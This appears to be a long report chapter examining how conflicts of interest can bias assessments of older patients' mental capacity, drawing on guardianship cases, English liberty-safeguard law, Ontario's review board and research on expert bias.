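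Plain facts are the easiest to check. Mrs Carter, another patient in the ward study, said she had managed alone and nobody came in to help. Her daughter said someone had been coming three times a day with her medication, and her grandsons had put out her meals. When an occupational therapist took Mrs Carter home, she couldn't work out how much water to put in the kettle. Poole and colleagues rightly say that this tested practical skills, not capacity. But it did show that she was mistaken about how she had been managing at home, and it would have shown the same if she had wanted to move into a care home.

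Checking can also help the patient. Staff had compared Mrs Friar's household to a circus, and a junior doctor had described her as "not all there". After a home visit, they changed their minds about her and her husband, and she was found to have capacity and went home.

Forecasts and diagnoses make worse tests than facts of this sort. A woman who denies a visible pregnancy has lost touch with something anyone can see, but a woman who denies that she will fall again is disputing a prediction that may turn out to be wrong. Emmett compares accepting the risks of living at home to skydiving. A skydiver who understands that the equipment could fail may jump anyway, with or without precautions. Professionals should ask whether an older person can process the risks of living at home in the same way, and should not infer incapacity from stubbornness about them.

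Another check is to set the suspect belief aside and see whether the person still has a reason for the decision. In *Re SB*, which Case contrasts with *Islington v QR*, a woman with bipolar disorder wanted to end her pregnancy and had some delusional beliefs about her husband and mother. She also gave a range of rational reasons that did not depend on the delusions, and Mr Justice Holman found that she had capacity. QR would have passed this check too. The woman who refused a hysterectomy would fail it, because she had no reason left without the belief that she was childless. Passing makes it less likely that the illness is producing the choice, but it does not prove capacity, since a person can offer one good reason and be unable to weigh it against anything else.

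An assessor can also usefully check whether the person has the same difficulty with other decisions. If an illness stops QR weighing information, it would be odd for it to affect her decision about one tenancy but leave her able to conduct a court case. The Court of Appeal has said that when a person has capacity in all other areas, it is particularly important to explain how the impairment causes this one inability. There may be a good explanation, such as a delusion about a particular relative, but the assessor has to give it.

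Some people hold a belief so rigidly that no evidence affects it. Harcarik and colleagues mention a patient, Ms G, who refused dialysis after her husband told her he was leaving. The psychiatrist and philosopher Jodi Halpern thought that an unrelenting emotion had frozen her beliefs and left her unable to deliberate. An assessor can check for this by offering new information and seeing whether the patient takes any notice of it. Rigidity alone cannot establish incapacity, because that standard would disqualify many devout people.

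The consultant most needs to know whether Mrs Pryce can't see the danger or won't admit it. He could tell her plainly that he is assessing her capacity, and that describing the risks will not commit her to the care home. Then he could ask her to explain, as fairly as she can, why the ward is so worried about her. If she mentions the gas, the tablets and a night on the kitchen floor, and says she is going home anyway, her earlier remark that everybody falls was probably bargaining. If she still can't name any of the dangers after someone has gone through them with her on a good morning, he has evidence of a problem with understanding, and he would have had the same evidence if she had agreed to the care home.

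## What the assessor stands to gain or lose from a finding of incapacity

Suppose Mrs Pryce clearly explains the ward's worries about the gas, the tablets and a night on the kitchen floor, and repeats that she is going home. The consultant now thinks she probably has capacity, but he has to sign the form, and he knows a coroner may question him if she goes home and dies after a fall.

This gives him an interest in the result that is separate from his opinion of her choice. He could admire her plan and still want to stop it because the last patient he sent home died within a week. Disagreement tends to change how he reads her answers and how dangerous he thinks her choice is, while an interest changes how much he would lose from each kind of mistake.

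### Six interests

Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where a court can appoint a guardian to decide for an adult who cannot. A hospital or nursing home often applies for the order and supplies the medical evidence, so court files and newspapers record its interests. *The Use and Misuse of Guardianship by Hospitals and Nursing Homes* (Hirschel and Smetanka, 2022) describes these interests in detail. Hirschel and Smetanka both work for organisations that campaign for older people or nursing home residents, and their examples reflect that, but they accept that hospitals sometimes have no alternative to guardianship.

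The first interest is control of the decision. According to ABA Journal's *Hospital Tries to Nix Power of Attorney*, a Chicago hospital wanted to move a woman with inoperable pancreatic cancer to a lower level of care, but her daughter, who held her power of attorney, objected. The hospital asked a court to cancel the daughter's authority and appoint a public guardian, arguing that the daughter was not acting in her mother's best interests. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, had refused to pay for the mother's care there.

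A finding of incapacity can also protect the assessor from blame. A hospital discharge planner told Hirschel and Smetanka that some patients get the "kiss of death" when a doctor notes that they are slightly confused, even temporarily. If such a patient lives alone without round-the-clock care, guardianship proceedings follow. The planner also said that doctors hesitate to contradict an earlier finding of incapacity, even when the patient has improved a lot, because they fear being accused of negligence if she comes to harm at home. This is one anonymous person's account, but the incentive is plausible.

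Hospitals also want to free up beds. At Boston Medical Center, patients who needed a guardian stayed an average of 150 days before the hospital hired outside lawyers to speed up guardianship petitions, and 39 days afterward. The shorter stays freed five to ten beds a day, and the hospital's own lawyers reported considerable savings.

Fees give people other than the assessor a stake in a finding of incapacity. An old Miami Herald report describes Florida hospitals that paid professional guardians or lawyers at least $1,200 to start proceedings. The guardians charged $30 to $75 an hour and typically signed the patients out to nursing homes or boarding houses.

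Some people want the property of the person being assessed. Hirschel and Smetanka mention April Parks, a professional guardian in Nevada who reportedly disposed of her wards' heirlooms and other possessions. She pleaded guilty to exploitation, theft and perjury, and was sentenced to 16 to 40 years in prison.

The last interest is relief from the work of care. A lawyer in Richmond, Virginia, was guardian to a 67-year-old man with a drug or alcohol problem who had been admitted to hospital with frostbite and gangrene. The lawyer put him in a nursing home and reserved the right to suspend his own duties as guardian if the man left, explaining, "I can't keep up with a fellow like that after he leaves the facility." According to Hirschel and Smetanka, many professional guardians accept only people who will live in an institution, where staff deal with emergencies and there is one monthly bill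 to pay.

In other circumstances, most of these interests would favour a finding of capacity. Staff on a ward short of beds might want Mrs Pryce to go home tonight, and a son who expects to inherit her house might want her to stay in it, because care home fees could use up its value. The carer who came in the mornings would lose a client if Mrs Pryce moved, while a daughter who had done her washing for ten years might want her to move to the care home. Knowing that an assessor has an interest is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the bias.

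### The cost of each mistake

A simple rule shows how an assessor's interest in the outcome can change the finding even if they read every answer fairly. Let *p* be the consultant's honest estimate of the probability that Mrs Pryce lacks capacity. Let *A* be how bad it would be to override her wrongly, and *B* how bad it would be to stand aside wrongly.

If he finds that she lacks capacity, he is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so his expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. If he stands aside, he is wrong with probability *p*, so his expected cost is *pB*. Finding incapacity is the cheaper option when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*A*, which rearranges to

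*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful (*A* = *B*), the assessor finds incapacity when *p* is above 0.5, which is the legal standard. But he responds to the harm he feels, and most of the harm falls on the woman he is assessing. He will not have to live in the care home, so he may feel only half of *A*. He may feel twice *B*, because he would have her death on his conscience and an inquest to attend. His threshold would then be 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 0.2.

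| What the assessor feels | *A* | *B* | Finds incapacity when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Extra fear of blame for a fall | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| The same fear, but only half the harm of a wrongful override | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Pressure for a bed that she would free by going home | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the consultant would override Mrs Pryce if he thought there was a 30 per cent chance that she lacked capacity, even though he thought she probably had it. If he did this knowingly, he would be breaking the law's rule. But few people put a number on such a judgement. He is more likely to ask himself whether he is happy for her to go home, notice that he isn't, and in good faith mistake his unease for doubt about her capacity.

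The effect on patients could be large. Suppose an assessor sees 200 patients whose chances of lacking capacity are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and he estimates every chance correctly. If he finds incapacity whenever the chance is above 50 per cent, he makes 25 false findings and misses 25 patients who lack capacity. If he lowers the threshold to 20 per cent, he misses only 4 but makes 64 false findings. His record would still look excellent if only the patients who came to harm at home were counted, because that count leaves out the false findings.

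A defender of risk-sensitive standards might say that the two errors are not equally harmful either, since a patient who goes home without really choosing to may die there. An assessor who sets *B* at four times *A* to protect the patient will use the same threshold of 0.2 as one who fears an inquest. The first at least has an argument, although English law rejects it, but nobody could tell their motives from their findings. The difference would show only if somebody else took over responsibility for what happened next, because then only the second assessor's threshold would rise.

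### When the applicant supplies the medical evidence

The American case closest to Mrs Pryce's is that of Margaret Roush, who entered a Michigan nursing home at 98. Staff found she could not take part in medical decisions, so a family friend, Robert Gallagher, began to make them under a document she had signed earlier. She soon seemed to recover and asked to go home. The nursing home's doctor and Mr Gallagher thought she should stay.

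Her family called the police, who found her very sharp. She met a lawyer and cancelled Mr Gallagher's authority, but the home still would not let her leave. When the lawyer asked a court to release her, the home's doctor stated that she was too ill to attend, and the court dismissed the case because she could not testify. The home then helped Mr Gallagher apply for guardianship and kept her from that hearing too, until the judge ordered it to bring her. At the next hearing, her lawyer, the court's investigator and Mr Gallagher all said she had capacity. The judge refused the application and she went home.

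Hirschel and Smetanka take this account from court papers filed on Ms Roush's side, some by the organisation Hirschel directs. The doctor may have sincerely believed that a woman of 98 was safer where she was. But the home kept her as a resident for as long as the courts relied on his opinion to decide both whether she had capacity and whether she could come to court to dispute it.

In Richmond, a hospital had influence over almost everyone involved in its guardianship cases. The *Richmond Times-Dispatch* reviewed more than 250 cases, many of them brought by Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) Health System. The hospital's law firm took patients to court and often asked for one of the firm's own lawyers to be made guardian. The hospital's lawyer also often recommended which investigator the court should appoint, although the investigator was supposed to be impartial. The hospital paid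 her more than the state would have, and she usually recommended the hospital's lawyer as guardian. The firm always asked the court to waive the seven days' notice due to the patient's family. Few patients had a lawyer, and few attended their hearings. One of the court's orders barred anyone from challenging the guardian's decisions.

Dogwood's *Hundreds of Richmond hospital patients lost their right to make medical decisions* adds that one of the firm's lawyers was guardian to 120 people at once, six times the limit for the state's public guardians. VCU denied that money played any part and said that too few patients were involved to affect its finances. VCU (2019) also published a statement in which one of its nurses objected to what she called inaccuracies in the series. A later review confirmed the newspaper's findings, according to a news report reposted by NASGA (2021), a group that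 campaigns against abuse by guardians. Two other hospital groups in Virginia did not let the lawyers who brought their petitions become guardians, so VCU's arrangement was not typical.

Nursing homes more often want payment. The *New York Times* asked researchers at Hunter College to examine a random sample of 700 guardianship cases filed in Manhattan between 2002 and 2012. CBS News' *How nursing homes collect debts* reports that nursing homes had brought more than 12 per cent of the cases, and nursing homes and hospitals together almost 29 per cent. Lawyers familiar with the system told the newspaper that nursing homes mainly use guardianship petitions to collect bills. The *Times* article, which Governing republished, acknowledges that some petitions may have followed family feuds, suspected embezzlement or a lack of relatives to arrange public funding.

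Lillian Palermo's case clearly shows a nursing home's financial motive for seeking guardianship. After her husband disputed its bills and complained that staff had dropped her, the home applied for legal power over her and her money. Its lawyer called guardianship "a legitimate means to get the nursing home paid". The home dropped the case after cashing Mr Palermo's cheque, although his payment would not have removed any need she had for a guardian's protection.

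Some judges have objected to nursing homes using guardianship to get paid. In 2006, a New York court refused one home's petition because the legislature had not created guardianship for that purpose. In another case, involving a 94-year-old resident, Judge Alexander Hunter said it would be an understatement to call the court "outraged" by the interested parties' behaviour, according to BioEdge.

Many weak petitions may never reach a judge. A nursing home administrator in Michigan asked a local ombudsman, an official advocate for residents, to help obtain emergency guardianship over seven residents who each owed $7,000 to $14,000. The ombudsman asked whether the residents lacked capacity and why it was an emergency. Within days, the home had settled all seven cases without going to court. Hirschel and Smetanka think the court would almost certainly have granted the petitions, since Michigan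 courts granted 10,372 guardianships in 2019 and refused 174. A refusal rate under 2 per cent could mean that applicants mostly bring strong cases or that the courts check too little, and these seven cases are some evidence that the courts check too little.

### What the guardianship cases leave open

These cases show motive and opportunity, but rarely that an interest produced a false finding of incapacity. Nobody disputed that Mrs Palermo lacked capacity. The home's interest affected who would decide for her and who would hold her money. In some of the VCU cases, courts appointed a guardian despite medical testimony that the patient had capacity, so the failure came after a correct assessment.

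Interests seem to influence the choice of guardian in Chicago too. *The hospital called the court* (Kornicki, 2026), drawing on a *Chicago Tribune* investigation, reports that hospitals there filed 369 guardianship petitions between January 2023 and June 2024. When patients had money or property, the hospitals usually asked for one private company, which charges more than the county's public guardian. According to an extract of the investigation reposted by NASGA (2025), when patients had little money, hospitals often sought the publicly funded state guardian and paid the cost. This pattern has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one, since a private company can hardly work for people who cannot pay it. The *Tribune* also found patients who objected and later won back their freedom, and others whose rapid improvement raised questions about whether they had needed a guardian. These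 are the cases to check for false findings of incapacity, though some of these patients may have lacked capacity when the hospital applied.

Timing can produce such cases without any bias. Up to a third of patients aged 70 and over become delirious in hospital, usually for between a couple of days and a few weeks. A hospital that needs the bed has a reason to assess early and no reason to wait, so an accurate assessment made during delirium can lead to a guardianship that lasts for years. Guardians can clear out a patient's home within weeks, so she may have nowhere to return to when she recovers.

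A study of older patients at the University of Michigan's hospital is harder to interpret. Kornicki (2026), in *The Hospital Pipeline*, gives its figures for 211 patients whom the hospital referred for guardianship between 2019 and 2024. Nearly all had come from their own homes, but only 20 per cent went back to them, and almost half received a professional guardian they did not know. But patients who need guardians are usually very ill, and the figures include no similar patients without guardians. The hospital had also waited about a month on average before applying, which doesn't suggest haste. In Michigan a spouse has no automatic right to make medical decisions, so the hospital may have had to go to court even when everyone agreed.

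### Relatives and carers as witnesses

Assessors who spend half an hour with a patient depend on other people to tell them how she manages at home. Those people may have asked for the assessment, and may have been quietly deciding for months what she can be trusted to do. If the work of caring for her or the prospect of getting her money influences what they report, their bias affects the finding even when the assessor has no stake in it.

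One way to check carers' reports is to watch the patient do the same things. Bressan, Vale and Speciali (2007), in *The daily life of patients with dementia*, did this with 25 patients and their family carers at a Brazilian hospital. One examiner asked each carer how well the patient could manage ten everyday tasks. Meanwhile, another watched the patient shop with cheques and cash in a mock shop, make coffee and a salad, and find the way around a hospital floor. Both examiners scored each task from 0 (no difficulty) to 3 (unable to do it), so the highest possible total was 30.

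The carers' answers averaged 24.8 and the patients' performance 16.0, so the carers reported far more disability than the examiners saw. One patient scored 3 in the laboratory but 21 on the carer's answers. Bressan and colleagues suggest that carers often do things for patients instead of with them, so they don't see what the patients can still do.

Other research has found the opposite. Gill, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Financial capacity in frontotemporal dementia and related presentations*, tested the financial skills of 45 patients at a Canadian clinic and asked a close relative of each to rate them too. The relatives of the 15 patients with Alzheimer's disease, mostly spouses, overestimated the patients' skills. Bressan and colleagues also note that earlier American and European studies had found carers too optimistic about everyday abilities. Carers can evidently be quite wrong,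 but the direction of their error follows no general rule, so an assessor cannot correct for it by simply adjusting their estimates down.

The two methods may also measure different things. *Let Us Talk Money*, a review of research on money and brain disease, distinguishes financial competence, which a tester can check in a controlled setting, from financial performance, which is how someone copes with real bills and pressures. Similarly, a woman might make perfect coffee in a laboratory with an examiner beside her but leave the gas on at home. In the Brazilian study, carers judged whether the patient could walk outside the neighbourhood without getting lost, but examiners tested this in a corridor the patient had visited before, so part of the gap was probably due to the examiners' task being easier.

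The evidence on why carers and tests disagree is thin. Among the earlier studies that Bressan and colleagues cite, one found that carers' depression affected their ratings but the burden of care did not, while others found the reverse. In *Assessment of apathy in neurological patients using the Apathy Motivation Index*, carers under more strain tended to rate patients as more apathetic than the patients rated themselves, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.57. However, the study compared carers with patients, who may be poor judges of their own apathy. Sicker patients may also be more tiring to look after and less aware of their condition, which would produce the same correlation without any bias. None of these findings distinguishes carers who stand to inherit from those who don't, or carers in conflict with the patient from those who get on with her.

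Doctors are not always more careful when relatives have money at stake. *Distinct attitudes of professionals from different medical specialties toward autonomy* (Pioltini, Mendes-Chiloff and colleagues, 2010) gave 20 Brazilian doctors an invented case about a 68-year-old widow with memory problems, a pension and rent from two properties. Her two sons, who live in another city, want a medical report on her. Her unmarried daughter, who lives with her, opposes this and says that they are after the money.

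Five of the doctors wanted to examine the widow before giving an opinion, and one of them explained that "economic interests are involved". Twelve judged from the description alone that she was incapable of making decisions, and three said they didn't know enough. The description is worrying, since the widow confuses salt with sugar and tries to wear her daughter's shoes. But much of it comes from the daughter and a neighbour, who have interests too. The daughter shares the widow's home and goes with her to collect her income, and the neighbour is paid to help her. The doctors did not see a version without the dispute over money, so we can't tell from the study how many of the five would have asked to see her anyway.

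### The argument from knowing the person

Cyril's daughter raised doubts about her father's capacity, settled them herself and took over his chequebook. Many people would defend her by pointing out that nobody knew him better. An outsider would not have realised that £300 was a strange amount for him to spend on fish. Excluding everyone with an interest in the result would rule out most of the people who could say what was normal for the person being assessed.

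Hospital staff lack this knowledge and sometimes disagree among themselves. In *Knowledge Exchanges and Decision-Making Within Hospital Dementia Care Triads*, a therapist describes doctors who plan to send a patient home by the end of the week, unaware that the patient hasn't walked since admission. Families can also protect a patient from a false finding of incapacity. Sarah Remer, a surgeon who studied confusion after operations, says in HealthDay's *Post-Op Delirium Common In Seniors, But Not All Hospitals Screen For It* (2026) that relatives often notice the first subtle changes in thinking. If a son says his mother was doing the crossword last week, the consultant has a good reason to wait before assessing her.

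People with dementia value their family's knowledge of them but see the danger in relying on it. In *A Real Bucket of Worms*, a 71-year-old woman wanted her family to check outsiders' advice because they "know me from the heart". Another participant pointed out that a carer might have "a mercenary viewpoint" and arrange things to suit himself.

Someone can know a person's wishes and still not follow them. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports a study in which Nicholas and colleagues showed 5,965 people descriptions of seriously ill patients, with the details varied at random. Some of the patients had signed a document asking for life-sustaining treatment. Participants recommended it for 66.3 per cent of those patients without dementia, but for only 41.0 per cent of those with it. The patients were imaginary and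 the participants had nothing to gain, so this gap must come from their views about life with dementia. A relative who shared those views and stood to inherit the patient's house would also have a financial reason to set the document aside.

Still, closeness has an advantage under the cost rule, because a loving son feels the harm of both mistakes. He would grieve if his mother died on the kitchen floor, and he would see her misery in the care home every Sunday. A stranger may feel little of either, but that does not make him neutral, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If he feels a twentieth of *A* and a fifth of *B*, his threshold is still 0.2.

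Knowing the person is therefore a good reason to hear relatives and carers, but a weaker one to let them decide whether the person has capacity. They can give the assessor most of what they know as evidence that staff can check, as Mrs Carter's daughter did when she told the hospital about the medication visits. For small daily decisions, passing on the evidence would take more time than the decision justifies, so the relative may as well judge capacity. The case for letting a relative judge is weak when the decision is where Mrs Pryce will live and that relative will get the house.

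### Separating interest from disagreement

Researchers could measure how much an assessor's stake in the outcome matters by extending the recorded-interview experiment, in which only the patient's choice varies. They would first ask each clinician for a recommendation, then say, at random, that the patient had chosen either that option or the opposite one. Half the clinicians would also be told that they would make the best interests decision themselves and answer for the result, and the other half that a different team would do both. Each clinician would then judge the patient's capacity.

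The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of clinicians who find that the patient lacks capacity.

| | Another team decides and answers for it | The assessor decides and answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient chose what the assessor recommends | 20% | 22% |
| Patient chose the opposite | 35% | 50% |

Here disagreement alone adds 15 percentage points and interest alone adds 2. But interest adds another 15 points when the assessor already disagrees, so it would do most of its harm in combination with disagreement. If the bottom row were 35 and 37 per cent, moving the decision to another team would achieve very little. The researchers would need about 170 clinicians in each group to have a good chance of telling 35 per cent from 50, which would be difficult but feasible. They would need more than twice as many to be confident that interest matters more when the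 assessor disagrees.

The experiment would probably understate the effect, because clinicians assessing a recorded patient won't face an inquest over their decision. Hospital records could help, because the number of free beds changes from day to day, mostly for reasons unrelated to any particular patient's mind. If, on crowded days, findings of incapacity became less common among patients who could go home at once and more common among those who could leave only once someone else had the power to place them, the need for beds would be a likely cause. The researchers would have to allow for winter, when wards are full, patients are sicker and assessors have less time.

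## Separate assessors, second opinions and courts as safeguards

Under an old legal maxim, no one may judge their own case. A judge who owned the house in dispute would have to hand the case to a colleague even if everyone trusted her, because nobody could tell how far her interest had affected the ruling, perhaps not even the judge herself. The consultant is in a similar position with Mrs Pryce, because he will lead the decision about where she lives if he finds she lacks capacity.

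English law still lets the consultant assess Mrs Pryce, largely because care staff could not call in an outsider before every bath. That is a poor reason when the decision is whether a woman ever goes home. But a second assessor with nothing to gain from the result would not protect Mrs Pryce much if she were the consultant's old friend from another hospital and he had phoned to ask her to come and confirm that Mrs Pryce can't manage.

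### Five requirements of independence

A separate assessment protects Mrs Pryce fully only if it meets five requirements:

- The assessor has no stake in the result, such as control, money, a free bed or protection from blame.
- The would-be decider does not appoint the assessor.
- The new assessor does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first.
- Mrs Pryce receives reasons that she can contest, with help if she needs it.
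- A reviewer can reverse the finding after considering whether she has capacity, and not merely whether the paperwork is in order.

The consultant's friend has no stake in the decision, but the consultant chose her and told her the answer he expected. An assessor from a national list would avoid that problem, but could still believe, as he does, that frail people with dementia belong in care homes. Even an excellent assessor is of limited use if Mrs Pryce never learns why she failed the assessment, or if nobody has the power to act on her reply.

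### HL and the hospital that meant well

The case of HL, an autistic man with very limited speech, forced England to take some of these safeguards seriously. According to the Council of Europe's *H.L. v. the United Kingdom*, he had spent over thirty years in a public hospital before he moved in with two carers, Mr and Mrs E, in 1994. In July 1997 he became agitated at a day centre, hit himself and banged his head against a wall. Doctors thought he should stay in hospital but did not formally detain him because he did not resist, so he got none of the safeguards that mental health law gives detained patients.

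Mr and Mrs E, his carers, wanted him back at once. The doctors decided when he could leave and when the couple could visit. Mr and Mrs E did not see him until November. The psychiatrist in charge said she would have stopped him if he had tried to leave.

In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that the United Kingdom had violated a vulnerable man's right to liberty. According to the judgment, available from the online law library BAILII, hospital staff took full control of him based on their own clinical assessments, made when they saw fit. The government asked the Court to presume that the staff had acted in good faith. The Court did not doubt that they had, but replied that safeguards exist to protect people from "misjudgments and professional lapses", a phrase it took from the British judge Lord Steyn.

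The government also argued that HL could have gone to court afterwards. The Court held that a later review does not replace proper rules for the original decision. It added that the review available to him was too narrow, because it did not let a judge decide on the merits whether his mental condition still justified keeping him there. A reviewer who can only ask whether the doctors acted unreasonably will leave many ordinary mistakes uncorrected.

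The HL case is strong authority for fixed procedures and for a reviewer with real power. It did not establish that the person who assesses capacity must always come from outside. It is also not an example of a false finding of incapacity, because nobody disputed that HL was legally incapable of consenting to his admission.

### The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards

England and Wales responded with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which came into force in 2009. A care home or hospital that wants to confine someone who lacks capacity must apply to a supervisory body, which in England is now the local council. That body selects people to assess whether the confinement is justified. One of the assessments covers the person's capacity to decide whether to stay there.

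The *Mental Capacity (Deprivation of Liberty: Standard Authorisations, Assessments and Ordinary Residence) Regulations* (2008) bar the council from choosing an assessor who is a relative of the person or has a financial interest in the case. People with a financial interest include the partners, directors and major shareholders of the organisation that runs the home. The Regulations also bar people involved in the person's care, but only from assessing best interests. The rules are therefore looser about a clinician who already knows the patient and has formed a view of what should happen to her than about relatives and people with a financial interest.

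The council may have a conflict of interest too, because it chooses the people who assess Mrs Pryce and, if it pays for her care, may save money by choosing one placement over another. It has to use an assessor from outside its staff only when it runs the home itself, and then only for the best interests assessment.

These safeguards would also come late for her, because they apply to her confinement. The consultant could assess her on the ward and arrange the care home before any outsider asked whether she had capacity.

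The scheme has also become very slow. The law allows 21 days for the assessments, but by 2022–23 the average wait was far longer. In 2014 the Supreme Court adopted a broad definition of deprivation of liberty, and Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* reports that applications in England rose from 13,715 to 137,540 in a single year. By 2022–23 councils were receiving around 300,000 a year and had a backlog of more than 120,000.

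The Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, which lawyers call AGNI, should shorten the queue for authorisations by narrowing the definition of deprivation of liberty. The Department of Health and Social Care expects far fewer authorisations in the long term, according to its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026). That would free assessors for people who are fighting to leave. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) describes one of them, a woman known as BW, who was objecting as loudly and as often as her condition allowed. Judge Hilder agreed that hers was not a marginal case and called it the "very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards.

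The drawback is that a person who seems content may no longer get an outside assessor. The home's staff will often be the first to judge whether she is content, and they have an interest in concluding that she is. The Department's guidance warns that compliance is not consent, and that sedation, fear or not wanting to be a burden can hide what a person wants. It tells providers to refer doubtful cases to the council, but this depends on the provider recognising that a case is doubtful.

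Even a judge can find it hard to establish whether a person is content. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) describes an Oxfordshire case in which a young woman with a learning disability had told different people different things about where she wanted to live. The judge drew no conclusion from her views and found that she was clearly deprived of her liberty in her supported home. A busy manager who had heard only one of those conversations might easily have drawn a conclusion from it.

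### The dispute over care home managers

In 2018 the government introduced a bill to replace the safeguards with a lighter scheme, the Liberty Protection Safeguards. An early version would have given care home managers assessments that councils were responsible for. Age UK (2018) objected to a "fundamental conflict of interest", because providers would assess arrangements within their own services.

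The providers agreed. Learning Disability Today quotes Martin Green, chief executive of Care England, as saying they were very concerned about the inherent conflict. They may also have disliked the extra work, but it is unusual for people to argue against being given a power.

Haynes and Samuel reported that the government then scaled back the managers' role. Mental Health Law Online's *Mental Capacity (Amendment) Bill 2017-19* lists amendments that barred anyone with a financial conflict of interest from carrying out an assessment and let the public body responsible for the case decide whether the manager should arrange the assessments. The Local Government Association (2018) welcomed the removal of managers from the pre-authorisation review. According to Parallel Parliament's *Mental Capacity (Amendment) Bill [Lords] Debate*, a minister promised that a specially approved professional would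 review every case in independent hospitals, whether or not the patient objected.

The two main parties still disagreed about the result. A minister told MPs that the changes ensured there was no conflict of interest in the managers' role (Hansard, 2019). The Labour MP Barbara Keeley had asked the Commons to reject the bill partly because, she said, it still "enshrines a conflict of interest" for independent providers.

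In her motion, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, she also complained that the bill did nothing to reduce the backlog. Both sides were partly right about the conflict of interest. The amendments kept people with a financial interest from carrying out assessments, but a manager who arranges the assessments may still influence who does them and what the assessors hear first.

The scheme would also let NHS trusts authorise confinement, which councils do under the present safeguards, according to a comparison by the British Institute of Human Rights. Mrs Pryce's own hospital could then authorise keeping her on its ward. An authorisation now lasts at most 12 months, after which a new one is needed, but under the scheme it could be renewed for up to three years.

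Parliament passed the bill in 2019, but no government has brought the scheme into force, so the old safeguards still apply in late 2026. Bond Solon's *Cheshire West Supreme Court Ruling 2026* recounts an earlier announcement that the scheme would not be implemented "in the life of this parliament". In October 2025 ministers revived the idea and planned a consultation for the first half of 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Consultation on Liberty Protection Safeguards to be launched by Government next year*. Mondaq's *The Government's AGNI Response* reports that the government responded to the Supreme Court ruling by promising more guidance, but without announcing plans for new legislation.

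### Ontario's review board

In Ontario, much as under the English rule, the practitioner who proposes a treatment normally judges whether the patient has the capacity to consent to it. A patient who disagrees with the finding can apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal that hears evidence and can replace the practitioner's finding with its own. Specially trained capacity assessors handle some other questions, such as whether a person can manage her property.

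The best-known case to pass through the Board is *Starson v Swayze*. Scott Starson, who had bipolar disorder and a gift for physics, refused medication because he said it dulled his thinking. His doctors found that he lacked capacity, and in 1999 the Board agreed. A judge overturned the Board's decision, and in 2003 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the judge's ruling by six votes to three. The majority held that a patient can have capacity without accepting his doctors' diagnosis, and thought that the Board had let its own view of Starson's best interests influence its finding.

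The Board had no stake in the result, was not appointed by the doctors, and could have overruled them. If the majority of the court was right, the Board repeated the doctors' mistake because it shared their opinion of the treatment. Critics of the ruling think that Starson's illness had taken away his ability to decide. If so, the doctors and the Board were right, and the highest court in the country, which had the final say, missed his incapacity.

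| Arrangement | No stake | Not appointed by the would-be decider | Separate errors | Reasons the person can contest | Power to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant assesses alone | No | No | No second assessor | Only if he shares them | Only if someone goes to court |
| Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards | Financial interests barred | Council appoints, and may also pay for care | Not checked | Yes, with a representative's help | Court of Protection |
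| Liberty Protection Safeguards (not in force) | Financial interests barred | A hospital trust could run its own cases | Not checked | Yes, with a supporter or advocate | Court of Protection |
| Ontario's Board | Yes | Yes | Not checked | Yes, at a hearing | Yes, and courts can reverse the Board |

None of these arrangements checks whether the second assessor tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Legislators would find it much harder to write a rule about fears that both assessors share, such as a fear of accidents with gas cookers, than one about shareholdings.

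### What an appointment does to an expert

Being appointed by one side can influence an expert who has nothing to gain from a particular answer. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the case files of sex offenders on two standard scales, one for psychopathy and one for the risk of reoffending. The experts all scored the same files, but the researchers told some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence.

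According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts first received free training on both scales. Weeks later, each met a lawyer who talked for about 15 minutes as a member of the prosecution or defence team and then left. The pay was the same for both sides and did not depend on the scores. Only four of the 108 experts guessed the case was not real.

On the 40-point psychopathy scale, the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs. Ordinary variation should produce a gap that large in that direction in under 3 per cent of pairs.

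The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal curve, the average prosecution expert would have scored an offender higher than about 80 per cent of the defence experts did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert was biased.

In real trials, lawyers might hire experts who already lean their way. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that randomly assigning experts to a side rules out this selection. In real hiring, it probably adds to the effect of working for one side.

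The experiment is a good reason not to let the consultant choose and brief the second assessor, even though it measured risk scores rather than capacity and a hospital's role differs from a prosecutor's. If 15 minutes with a stranger can shift trained experts' scores on a detailed scale, a phone call from a friend could plausibly shift a yes-or-no judgement about a woman whose answers are open to interpretation.

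### Training, structured interviews and disclosure

The training these experts received taught them how to use the scales but did not prevent the bias. A course about bias itself might do better, but it would have to reach experts who think bias happens to other people and so have little reason to apply the lesson to themselves. When Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to bias, those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced experts.

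A hospital could test a bias course by giving it to half its assessors, chosen at random. Some weeks later, all the assessors would watch the recorded interview with Mrs Pryce, each randomly assigned a version in which she chooses her house or one in which she chooses a care home. If the course works, her choice should affect the findings of the assessors who took it less than the findings of those who did not. Asking assessors whether they found the course useful would not show whether it reduced bias.

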